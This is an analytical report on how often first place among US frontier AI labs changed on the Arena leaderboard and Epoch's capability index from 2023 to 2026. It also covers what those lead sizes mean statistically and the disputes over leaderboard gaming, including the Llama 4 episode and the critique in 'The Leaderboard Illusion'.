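# Changes of leadership among US frontier AI labs and what they show about the size of leads, 2023 to 2026

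## How the rankings work, and OpenAI's first year at the top, 2023 to spring 2024

Since 2023 a handful of American companies have taken turns at the top of the public rankings of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many commentators argue that because first place changes hands often, no company can be far ahead. They add that a company with rivals close behind has an incentive to release its next model sooner or to spend less on safety, which is known as race pressure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, supplies figures for the first half of the argument: in March 2026 four companies stood within 25 points of one another at the top of Arena, one of the most cited rankings. The report concluded only that competition was moving toward cost, reliability and performance in particular domains. Inferring race pressure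 from these figures takes further steps, and none of them is safe without knowing how large a lead 25 points represents.

This report concerns five frontier labs, the industry's term for companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models that power it. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok. Meta, the owner of Facebook, became known in the field for Llama, a family of models that anyone could download.

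### Arena: votes on preference

Arena began in May 2023 as LMSYS Chatbot Arena, a project of researchers at UC Berkeley, Stanford and three other universities. It later became LMArena, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a paper mostly critical of the site. It is now called Arena.

Anyone can visit the site and type in a question or task. The site sends it to two models and shows their answers side by side, labelled Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation before picking a winner, declaring a tie, or rating both answers as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Visitors can also compare models whose names they know, but those votes do not count, according to Arena's *FAQ*. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that set out the method, reports that the site had collected around 240,000 votes from some 90,000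 users by January 2024.

Arena's creators asked voters for comparisons because they saw no way to hold so many strangers to one grading standard. Later evidence supports that choice. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. Voters grew harsher. In fourteen pairs that were often compared in both years, the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But when voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often at the end as at the beginning. The change in standards therefore has little effect on the ranking, which is based on which model wins each comparison.

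To turn votes into scores, Arena fits what statisticians call a Bradley-Terry model. Each AI model gets one number, and the chance that it beats another depends only on the difference between their two numbers. The software searches for the set of numbers that makes the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. Arena then stretches the result onto a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. If one model's score exceeds another's by d points, its expected share of wins is

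1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A score of 1,500 means nothing by itself, because predictions depend only on the gap between two scores. In the AI Index figures for March 2026, Anthropic led xAI by 8 points, so voters would be expected to prefer Anthropic's answer about 51% of the time (1/(1 + 10^(−8/400)) ≈ 0.51). Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI on the same date corresponds to 53%, and a 205-point gap would correspond to about 76%.

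| Gap in Arena points | Leader's expected share of wins | Direct votes needed to tell it from an even match |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 51% | about 7,250 |
| 22 | 53% | about 960 |
| 205 | 76% | about 14 |

The last column is a rough calculation at the 95% confidence level that treats every vote as independent. Arena's ratings also use indirect comparisons, since two models that are rarely matched against each other still have opponents in common, but small gaps still take many votes to establish, far more than large ones do.

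For this reason each score comes with a confidence interval, the range within which the true value plausibly lies. LMSYS at first used the chess method itself, which updates a rating after every game and gives recent games more weight. It explained in its *Chatbot Arena* update of December 2023 that it had switched because a fixed version of a model, unlike a chess player, does not improve or decline, so the order of the votes should not matter. The new fit gave steadier scores and more accurate intervals. Chiang and colleagues then defined a model's rank as one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own, which allows several models to share first place. Arena has since given every model its own rank, with a "rank spread" beside it running from the best to the worst position that the intervals permit. The rank column alone therefore shows a sole leader even when the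 statistics may show a tie.

Voters tend to prefer long answers with headings, bold type and lists, so LMSYS (2024) introduced "style control" to separate that preference from their judgment of the content. The AI Index uses scores with style control on, so its figures for 2023 differ from those shown on the site that year.

### Indexes of capability

A vote records which answer someone liked. In *Command R+ now ranked 6th on the LMSYS Chatbot Arena*, the developer and blogger Willison (2024) valued the site for capturing the "vibes" of a model, which other tests miss. LMSYS itself warned in *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023) that ordinary users write few prompts hard enough to separate strong models, and often cannot tell which answer to a difficult question is right. Casual users are also more likely to penalize a refusal than a subtle error.

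Benchmarks set tasks with answers that a grader can check. A single benchmark becomes less useful for comparing models as they approach full marks, and scores from different benchmarks aren't in the same units. To address both problems, the research group Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve relating a model's ECI to its expected score. Easy benchmarks help distinguish between weak models and hard ones between strong models, and results from models that took both kinds allow Epoch to put them on the same scale. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

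The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index also combines benchmarks in reasoning, science, coding and other skills. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs these benchmarks itself and replaces the component tests between versions, so scores from different versions are not comparable.

The ECI and Arena can rank models differently without either being wrong, because a model can solve harder problems than its rival and still write answers that people like less.

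### What counts as a lead

The simplest way to measure a lead is in points, as the gap in score between the top model and the best model from another company. A lead in time is how long a rival takes to match the leader. One can count the days the leader stays at the top, or convert points into months using the usual rate of improvement among the best models. Epoch AI found that the highest ECI scores rose by 6 points a year among models without built-in reasoning, and by 14 a year after September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. A one-point lead therefore equals two months at the older pace but less than four weeks at the newer one.

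The leading model changes whenever a new model takes first place, but the leading lab changes only when first place passes from one company to another. A company that replaces its own top-ranked model therefore adds to the count of model changes but not to the count of lab changes.

All of these measures cover released models. A lab may be testing a better model internally. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, such a model can collect votes under a code name, but Arena doesn't publish its score until the lab releases the model or publicly promises to launch it within two weeks.

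### GPT-4's year in first place

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, seven weeks before Arena opened. The launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), included the site's first table, which ranked only nine open models, with LMSYS's own Vicuna on top. GPT-4 entered the table a week later in first place.

The AI Index puts OpenAI's best model at 1,322 in early 2023 and Google's at 1,117, the 205-point gap in the table above. Google's entry that May was PaLM 2, which by LMSYS's rough estimate lost 20.9% of its battles because it refused to answer. It also did badly in languages other than English. Some of the 205 points therefore reflect refusals and weak language coverage, but some reflect a real lead in ability, as LMSYS also found PaLM 2's reasoning weak.

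Anthropic was a closer rival to OpenAI than Google was. The first table to include GPT-4 was in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023). GPT-4 scored 1,274 and Anthropic's Claude scored 1,224, a gap that predicts GPT-4 would win 57% of the time. Claude had won 32 of the 66 direct matches that did not end in a tie. Two weeks later, with twice as many votes, the gap was 30 points. These early scores were uncertain. LMSYS later found a 49-point gap between the March and June versions of GPT-4, and could not at first rule out that a change in the voters had caused it. Still, nothing in the scores suggests that Anthropic was a year behind.

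Yet Anthropic did not pass OpenAI for another ten months, and in the meantime it fell further behind. OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, and by December Arena voters had put it first with 1,217 points, 99 more than Anthropic's latest model, Claude 2.1. GPT-4 Turbo replaced another OpenAI model at the top, so the leading lab did not change. On the ECI, which is based on benchmarks, the original GPT-4 stayed in the lead. Epoch AI counts it as the leader for 352 days, by far the longest run in its data, so no version of GPT-4 Turbo released in that time scored higher.

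Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took first place on Arena on 26 March 2024, according to an article by Benj Edwards of Ars Technica excerpted in the newsletter Ben's Bites. Versions of GPT-4 had held the position since about 10 May 2023. The table in Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking* has Claude 3 Opus at 1,253 and two versions of GPT-4 Turbo at 1,251 and 1,248, with all three ranked joint first. Jeffrey (2024), in TechSpot's *GPT-4 loses its position as "best" LLM to Claude-3 in LMSYS benchmark*, correctly called the result a three-way tie within the margin of error. A two-point lead predicts a 50.3% share of wins, and it would take more than 100,000 direct votes to tell that from an even match. Claude 3 Opus had 33,250 votes against all opponents together.

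Epoch dates the same event earlier, to 29 February, because it counts a lead from the day of a model's release, using scores calculated long afterward. (29 February is also the date in the model's version name; Anthropic announced Claude 3 publicly on 4 March.) Arena has to show visitors a new model and wait for their votes. Its current rules require at least 1,000 votes, and the 26 March update drew on more than 70,000 new ones. Arena's date therefore shows when people noticed the change, but Epoch's is better for measuring how long rivals took to catch up.

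Reactions to the change of leader varied. In the part of *Updated GPT-4 is ahead of Claude 3 Opus in the Chatbot Arena* (2024) first published on 27 March, the German news site The Decoder concluded that OpenAI's lead was slipping and that Google's underwhelming launch of Gemini had helped to hide this. Willison (2024), in *The king is dead*, was glad that the best available models came, for the first time, from a company other than OpenAI. But he added that GPT-4 was over a year old and that "it took that year for anyone else to catch up."

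Whether OpenAI's lead lasted a year depends on which model it is measured from. A year is right for the original GPT-4, which by late March 2024 had fallen to 1,185 on Arena, below Google's Gemini Pro and Anthropic's mid-range Claude 3 Sonnet. But to take first place on Arena, Claude 3 Opus had to beat GPT-4 Turbo, which was less than five months old. Judged by Arena votes, then, Anthropic took less than five months to match OpenAI's latest work, while judged by the ECI, on which GPT-4 Turbo was no advance, it took about a year.

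OpenAI released another version of GPT-4 Turbo on 9 April, and on 11 April that model retook first place on Arena, as ZDNET's *GPT-4 Turbo reclaims the 'best AI model' crown from Anthropic's Claude 3* reported. Anthropic had led for 16 days. Tom's Guide and Jeffrey had both predicted that Anthropic's lead would be short, but they expected GPT-5 to end it, not a revision of GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-5 did not appear until August 2025. The Decoder noted that Claude 3 Opus remained ahead on prompts of more than 500 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text).

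The ECI shows the same reversal. Epoch AI's *Claude 3 Opus* page gives that model 126 points and ranks it first among the 45 models tracked at its release. Epoch AI's page for the model that overtook it, *GPT-4 Turbo (Apr 2024)*, also gives 126 points, and ranks it first among 47. Because both scores round to 126, the gap was less than one point, or less than two months of progress at the pace of those years. In the spring of 2024 a lead this small lasted 16 days on Arena. In May 2023 OpenAI had led Anthropic there by only 30 to 50 points, but it kept first place for more than ten months.

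## Spring 2024 to summer 2025: more companies reach first place, and the ranking is challenged

OpenAI regained first place in April 2024 with GPT-4 Turbo and then kept it with GPT-4o. At the end of April, a model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on Arena without a company name. Willison guessed on 29 April that it was a preview of an OpenAI release, and an error message soon confirmed this. OpenAI released the model as GPT-4o on 13 May. LMSYS announced that the test versions had outscored every other model by about 50 points. The lead on the public ranking seems to have been smaller, since Synthedia's *Accolades for OpenAI's GPT-4o Are Rising* put GPT-4o "just ahead" of the April version of GPT-4 Turbo.

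Google took first place for the first time on 1 August, with an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. OODA Loop's *Google Gemini 1.5 Pro leaps ahead in AI race, challenging GPT-4o* gave the scores as 1,300 for Gemini, 1,286 for GPT-4o and 1,271 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Google mentioned its lead in a product keynote on 13 August. A day later, OpenAI retook first place with a new version of GPT-4o. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI knocks Gemini off the top of chatbot leaderboard* (2024) reported a score of 1,314 and a lead of 17 points, based on more than 11,000 votes.

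From that August to the following March, first place passed from one company to another at least seven times.

| First place from | Model | Company | Lead over the best rival company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | – |
| 1 August 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | Google | 14 points |
| 14 August 2024 | GPT-4o, August version | OpenAI | 17 points |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI | – |
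| 14 November 2024 | Gemini-exp-1114 | Google | – |
| 20 November 2024 | GPT-4o, November version | OpenAI | – |
| 21 November 2024 | Gemini-exp-1121 | Google | – |
| By 6 December 2024 | Gemini-exp-1206 | Google | – |
| By 18 February 2025 | Grok 3 | xAI | – |
| 4 March 2025 | GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, on the same day | OpenAI, xAI | 4 points between them in April |
| 25 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 32 points in April |

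A dash marks a lead whose size the accounts cited in this section do not give.

The table does not show what may have been one of the larger advances of the period, OpenAI's o1-preview, because OpenAI already held first place on Arena and only the leading model changed. o1-preview was one of the first reasoning models. The Decoder reported that it placed first in every Arena category, though it and the smaller o1-mini had only about 6,000 votes. Epoch AI's *o1-preview* page gives it 134 points on the ECI, against 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 128 for GPT-4o. Its four-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet equals a little over three months of progress at the faster pace that began during 2024.

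The same scores put Claude 3.5 Sonnet two points above GPT-4o on the ECI, but Arena voters rated it 15 points lower. Anthropic did not lead Arena at any of the dates in the table.

### How xAI caught up

Musk founded xAI in 2023. By late August 2024 its Grok 2 shared second place on Arena with two versions of Gemini, and Grok 3 ranked first in every category on the site the day after its launch in February 2025. Willison quoted Andrej Karpathy, a researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, who tried Grok 3 for about two hours and placed it around the level of o1-pro, OpenAI's strongest model. Karpathy wrote that "this timescale to state of the art territory is unprecedented." He put the timescale at about a year, though it was closer to two counting from xAI's founding.

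The established labs' lead in research experience evidently did not keep xAI out for long, but catching up was expensive. xAI trained Grok 3 at Colossus, a data center in Memphis that was among the largest in the world and that few startups could have paid for. Its rise is better evidence that enough money could make up for what the established labs knew than that anyone could join them. Karpathy compared Grok 3 with OpenAI's best released model, so his comparison doesn't show how far ahead OpenAI's internal work was.

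### Which leads were larger than the noise

In the Arena table that Willison copied on 17 April 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 1,439 points, with a confidence interval from 1,434 to 1,446. The best model from another company, a new version of GPT-4o, had 1,407, with an interval ending at 1,413. The intervals are 21 points apart, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the lead. With a 32-point difference in scores, voters would probably prefer Gemini about 55% of the time.

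The two models that had reached the top together in March were much closer. Grok 3 had 1,402 points and GPT-4.5 had 1,398, and their intervals overlapped. By a rough calculation that holds all other scores fixed, GPT-4.5 would have tied Grok 3 if about 80 of its 14,520 votes had been wins instead of losses. About 400 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 9,013 votes would have had to change from wins to losses to erase its lead.

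Scores can also change depending on which votes are counted. In May 2025 Arena introduced an interface that lets visitors continue a conversation after voting, with the winning answer passed to a new pair of models. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* compared scores based only on the first vote in each conversation with scores based on all votes. Counting the later votes lowered the scores of every Gemini model and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and neither method is obviously wrong.

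Both changes of leading lab in August 2024 reflected voters' preferences rather than noise. The ranks show this because Arena still derived them from the models' confidence intervals. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), published two weeks after OpenAI regained the lead, ranks the August version of GPT-4o first and both experimental Geminis second, so OpenAI's lead over them was larger than the noise. The older GPT-4o, which Google had overtaken on 1 August, is fifth, and its interval lay entirely below Gemini's.

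### Style control

Style control helps to show whether voters preferred the substance of those answers. For each comparison, the software records how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. It divides each difference by the total for both answers, so 40 tokens counts as much longer than 20, while 520 and 500 count as nearly equal. The statistical model then estimates the effect of each difference on votes together with the scores, so a model no longer gets credit for wins that the length and formatting of its answers would predict.

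Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with about 0.03 or less for lists, headings and bold type.

With style control, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell from joint sixth to 11th and 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from sixth to fourth. OpenAI's August version of GPT-4o stayed alone in first place, but the experimental Gemini of 1 August and the older GPT-4o were now tied for second. Google's first spell at the top thus depended on a lead over OpenAI that disappears once length and formatting are taken into account. On hard prompts with style control, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic shared first place.

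Style control may overcorrect. LMSYS acknowledged that the method relies on observed votes rather than an experiment. It gave the example of a reasoning problem, where an answer that works through the steps may be both longer and better, so style control can give it less credit than it deserves. The method also adjusts only for features that someone has thought to measure. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) extended it to emoji and positive tone.

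### Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta showed how far a company could move a model up the ranking by appealing to voters' tastes. It released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April, and an entry named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" went to second place on Arena. People who downloaded Maverick found it weaker than that rank suggested. The model on Arena was a different version, which Meta had tuned for conversation.

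Arena responded within days. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it wrote that Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference." It published more than 2,000 of the entry's comparisons so that people could judge the answers. It also promised to tighten its rules and added the downloadable version to the site, where it placed 32nd. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions.

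Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not dispute that the two versions differed. In an interview that Willison excerpted, he said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a Maverick that could be "way at the top", and that the released model had no such tuning. He called many such benchmarks easy to game and pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, "a great model", was nowhere near first place. Zuckerberg had a reason to play down a ranking on which his company had just done badly. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 20th on Arena at the end of April, even though it was that month's most used model on OpenRouter, which sells developers access to models from many companies.

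### The Leaderboard Illusion

Later that April, a team led by researchers at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, published *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Cohere's own models compete on Arena, and the company had complained in November 2024 that Arena included them in too few comparisons. The paper's co-authors included researchers at Princeton, Stanford and the Allen Institute for AI. The team collected records of two million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. To find unreleased models, it also sampled about 5,800 comparisons between January and March 2025 and checked how the anonymous models answered when asked who made them.

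It found 27 unreleased Meta models on Arena in the month before Llama 4, and 10 from Google over the three months. Arena published scores only for models that the companies later released, so a company could test many versions, release the one with the best score and leave the other results unpublished.

This can inflate a rating even when all the versions are equally good. Suppose a model's true score is 1,300, and each test is equally likely to give 1,290 or 1,310. A company that tests once gets 1,300 on average. A company that tests two identical copies and publishes the higher result gets 1,290 only if both tests come out low, which happens a quarter of the time, so its average is 1,305. Real errors are closer to a bell curve. If their typical size (one standard deviation) is 10 points, the best of ten identical copies will score about 1,315 on average and the best of 27 about 1,320.

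The Cohere team tried this on the live site by submitting two identical copies of one of its models. They scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059. The paper estimated much larger gains in a simulation, but its figures conflict. One passage gives about 100 points from 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from 20.

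Arena rejected these estimates. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* pointed out that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so their difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company exploits such noise when it publishes the best of several results. Arena had a stronger objection to the estimated size of the effect. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note in Arena's defense, explains that *The Leaderboard Illusion* drew its simulated scores from a bell curve of its own chosen width, which determined the answer. Arena ran its own simulation on real votes and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes came in.

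Arena's figure is plausible. In the April 2025 table, a model with 3,325 votes had a confidence interval of about 11 points either way, which implies a typical error of nearly 6 points. With that error, the highest-scoring of 50 identical copies would score about 13 points too high.

The technical note also distinguishes luck from real differences between versions. If a company tests ten versions that voters like to different degrees and releases the favorite, its higher score is genuine, and Arena considers helping companies find that version part of a benchmark's purpose. This is a fair answer if voters' preferences are what matter, but it is less convincing for anyone who treats Arena as a measure of capability, because Llama 4 had made it clear that voters' preferences could differ from capability. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, complained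 that Arena's first replies avoided the issue of selection, and asked it to list how many versions the company had tested beside each leading model.

Both sides were partly right about whether Arena favored some companies. Arena replied that any company could test as many models as its capacity allowed, and that it had published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024. It had run nine such tests for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But in the same reply, Arena promised to "explicitly state" in future that companies could test several versions at once, so the paper was right that the written rules had not made this clear. The paper's sample also contained no unreleased models from academic labs.

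The paper's other main charge was that the largest companies got most of the data. By its estimate, Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. Arena answered that open models made up 40.9% of the total, and accused the paper of counting only fully open-source ones. The two sets of numbers are close, since adding the paper's 8.9% for fully open-source models to its 29.7% gives 38.6%. Arena also confirmed that it deliberately showed the best models more often to make the site more pleasant to use.

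To measure the effect of such data, the team trained three copies of a small Cohere model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. It then compared their answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%, a relative gain of 112% from first to last. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. Arena objected that a test with an AI judge and a fixed set of prompts is not equivalent to Arena, and the 112% is certainly not a gain in Arena score. But the experiment makes it likely that Arena data helps with Arena-like prompts in particular. Users also repeat prompts, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

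The team also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it listed only 47 as retired. This matters less for first place, because the leaders were new models in constant use.

### What Arena changed

Arena adopted some of the recommendations. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised to publish a list of retired models from June 2025 and every vote behind the ranking from July. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it began giving less weight to frequent pairings that July, which widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties. In September it started discarding votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. It also began to label a score "preliminary" when the model had collected votes before its release, until enough new votes arrived. This partly answers the objection about selection, because votes cast after a version is chosen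 are not affected by the luck that helped it get chosen.

The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) also address the Llama 4 case. A company that enters a model before releasing it must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena removes the entry if it does not. Companies may still test several versions, and the rules don't require Arena to publish how many. Arena had promised to release every vote, but it now promises to release "a fraction of the data".

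### Which changes of leader the faults could explain

Only 4 points separated Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, so luck in picking the best of several tested versions could easily have decided their order. Arena's statement about Cohere's nine tests implies that xAI and OpenAI each ran about three to five tests in early 2025. With 3,000 votes per test, picking the highest-scoring of that many identical versions adds 5 to 7 points.

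The November 2024 changes of leader are also suspect. The Cohere team argued that no company could develop two leading models in a week, so Google must have been testing several versions at once. This inference is reasonable, and it means that three changes of leading lab in eight days are weak evidence of the pace of research. It does not show that either score was inflated, since voters may simply have preferred the second version.

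Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead was too large to be explained by luck. Testing ten identical versions with 3,000 votes each and choosing the best would add about 9 points, and Google led by 32. Length and formatting don't explain the lead either, because Gemini was also alone in first place under style control, which adjusts for them. OpenAI's return to first place in August 2024 passes both tests on the overall ranking, but not on hard prompts. Voters did prefer Google's model two weeks earlier, but its lead disappears under style control.

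Tuning for voters' tastes is harder to rule out. It lifted Maverick by about 30 places, far more than luck could have, and Arena's votes alone are not enough to determine whether a leading model got its rank the same way. Benchmarks with checkable answers can help, and they support o1-preview's lead on Arena, since it also scores above GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the ECI.

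## Summer 2025 to December 2026: short leads, and rankings that disagree

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, and it kept first place on Arena for more than four months. *The Evolution of Global AI LM Rankings* (2026), a comparison of Arena's top five each July by the Japanese bank MUFG, shows it still ahead of xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3 that July. OpenAI did not regain first place on Arena until it released GPT-5 in August. On the ECI, Gemini 2.5 Pro led for only 22 days, until OpenAI released o3 on 16 April.

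### First place on Arena

| First place | Model | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 1,439 in April |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | – |
| November 2025 | Grok 4.1 | xAI | – |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | – |
| By March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 1,503 |
| By July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 1,506 in September |
| Late September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 1,509 |
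| About 30 September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 1,525 |
| About 29 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1,528 |

Grok 4.1 led only briefly before Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. *Google Dominates Arena Leaderboards (For the Moment)* reported that Gemini 3 Pro then led Arena's main ranking, for text, and its separate rankings for web development and vision.

The leading model changed at least eight times in this period, but the leading lab may have changed as few as five times. Anthropic was first in March, April, July and September 2026, with three different models. The April ranking is from MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in April 2026* (2026). Anthropic gained almost nothing in points when Fable 5 replaced Opus 4.6. In September, Arena scored Fable 5 at 1,506 and Opus 4.6, which was four months older, at 1,505.

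Opus 5.5 lost first place in Arena's text ranking within days. Arena added it on 25 September and Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, dates both additions a day or two later and gives the scores in the table. With Argon's 16-point lead, voters would be expected to prefer its answer to Opus 5.5's about 52% of the time.

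### A crowded top, then a wider one

In the spring of 2026 the leading companies were unusually close on Arena. Stanford HAI found that the top four had spanned about 97 points in the previous year's *AI Index*. By March 2026 Anthropic (1,503), xAI (1,495), Google (1,494) and OpenAI (1,481) were within 22 points. Voters would be expected to prefer the leader to the fourth-placed company 64% of the time with a 97-point gap, and 53% of the time with a 22-point gap. The companies had therefore converged in what Arena measures, although their exact order was uncertain.

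By autumn the gap between the top companies had widened again. In the ranking that Arena (2026) published on 22 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,527 points, Meta's Muse Wonder 1,512 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 1,507. Those three companies filled the first 15 places, and the model in 15th had 1,493. The gap between the first and fourth companies was therefore at least 34 points, about 50% more than in March. OpenAI had no model in the first 15, although GPT-6 Astra had been in the ranking since 11 September. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had come out only days earlier.

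Meta made the largest gain. Its best score in March was 1,335, which was 168 points behind Anthropic, and Stanford HAI blamed a slowdown in Meta's releases. With a gap of that size, voters would be expected to choose Anthropic's answer over Meta's 72% of the time. On 8 April Meta released Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models. Muse Spark 1.1 was fifth on Arena in July, and by November Meta was 15 points from first place.

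After Llama 4, a high Arena rank for a Meta model needs support from other measures. Muse Spark's rank is supported by two results that tuning for voters' tastes would not produce. Muse Spark scores 154.6 on the ECI, above Gemini 3 Pro's 153.4 and Llama 4 Maverick's 133.0. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Muse Spark 1.3 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5 on an index of coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out programming tasks over many steps.

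xAI went the other way. On 8 April it had four of the first 12 places on Arena, the highest of them fourth. In July it had none of the first five, and in November none of the first 15. It had not stopped releasing models, since Arena added Grok 4.3 in May, Grok 4.6 in August and Grok 4.7 in September. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 had fallen to 60th a year after its release. Opus 4.6, by contrast, was still seventh after nine months. xAI remained competitive on some other tests: in late October Grok 4.7 scored 1,638 on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, against 1,609 for Gemini 4 Carbon.

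### How long leads last on the ECI

In July 2026 Epoch AI published a study of how long each leading model had stayed first on the ECI. The 17 leaders after GPT-4 stayed first for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads was o1's, at 98 days, compared with 352 for GPT-4. In *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, The Decoder wrote that the lead had "changed hands 17 times" and concluded that competition had become much fiercer.

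The number 17 counts models, however. Grouping Epoch's leaders by company gives a different picture.

| Company in first place | Models | Period | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February to 9 April 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 9 April to 20 June 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June to 12 September 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | 12 September 2024 to 25 March 2025 | 194 |
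| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March to 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 16 April to 18 November 2025 | 216 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November to 11 December 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | 11 December 2025 to at least 16 June 2026 | 187 |

The leading lab changed eight times, about half as often as the leading model. From 12 September 2024 to mid-June 2026, OpenAI was first on 597 of 642 days (93%) and Google on the other 45. Most of the short leads in that period ended because OpenAI replaced its own model, so the median lead of seven weeks is a poor measure of how soon a rival would catch up.

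This recount seriously weakens the claim that the companies take turns leading, at least on the ECI. But OpenAI's margins were often small. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scores 155.9, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which scores 155.6. If the scores had been reversed, Anthropic would have led for the next four weeks.

OpenAI's ranking also benefits from its Pro models, which use more computation on each answer and cost more to use. If they were excluded, Anthropic would have led for a week in April 2026 with Opus 4.7 and taken the lead again on 9 June with Fable 5. Grok 4 would have tied o3 for the four weeks before GPT-5. OpenAI would still have been first, alone or tied, on about 90% of the days. The finding that OpenAI held first place for a long time is therefore fairly robust, but it does not imply that OpenAI was ever far ahead during that time.

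Epoch ranks models by their estimated scores and counts any model that beats the top score as the new leader, however small the margin. It acknowledges that some changes of leader fall within the confidence intervals, and that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. The intervals are so wide that those of o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap, even though o1-mini took first place from Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 6.6 points, the largest step since GPT-4.

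GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3, with an interval from 158.4 to 170.3, and Fable 5 scores 161.0, with an interval from 158.2 to 169.2. The gap of 0.3 points equals about a week of progress and could easily reverse. Epoch recalculates every score as it adds models and benchmarks. Its scores for o1-preview, a model that has not changed since 2024, differ by almost two points between the model's own page and the July data. The study counts 17 leaders after GPT-4, but the July scores yield only 16. The missing leader could be Fable 5, if an earlier calculation put it ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro.

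### How many months behind

The table estimates how far behind each company was in mid-June 2026, based on its best scored model. It converts the gap in points to months at 14 points a year, and gives the date when a leading model first reached the same score.

| Company | Best model | ECI | Months behind, from points | When a leader first reached that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 0 | – |
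| Anthropic | Fable 5 | 161.0 | 0.2 | April 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5.3 | February 2026 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 5.8 | December 2025 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 154.3 | 6.0 | December 2025 |

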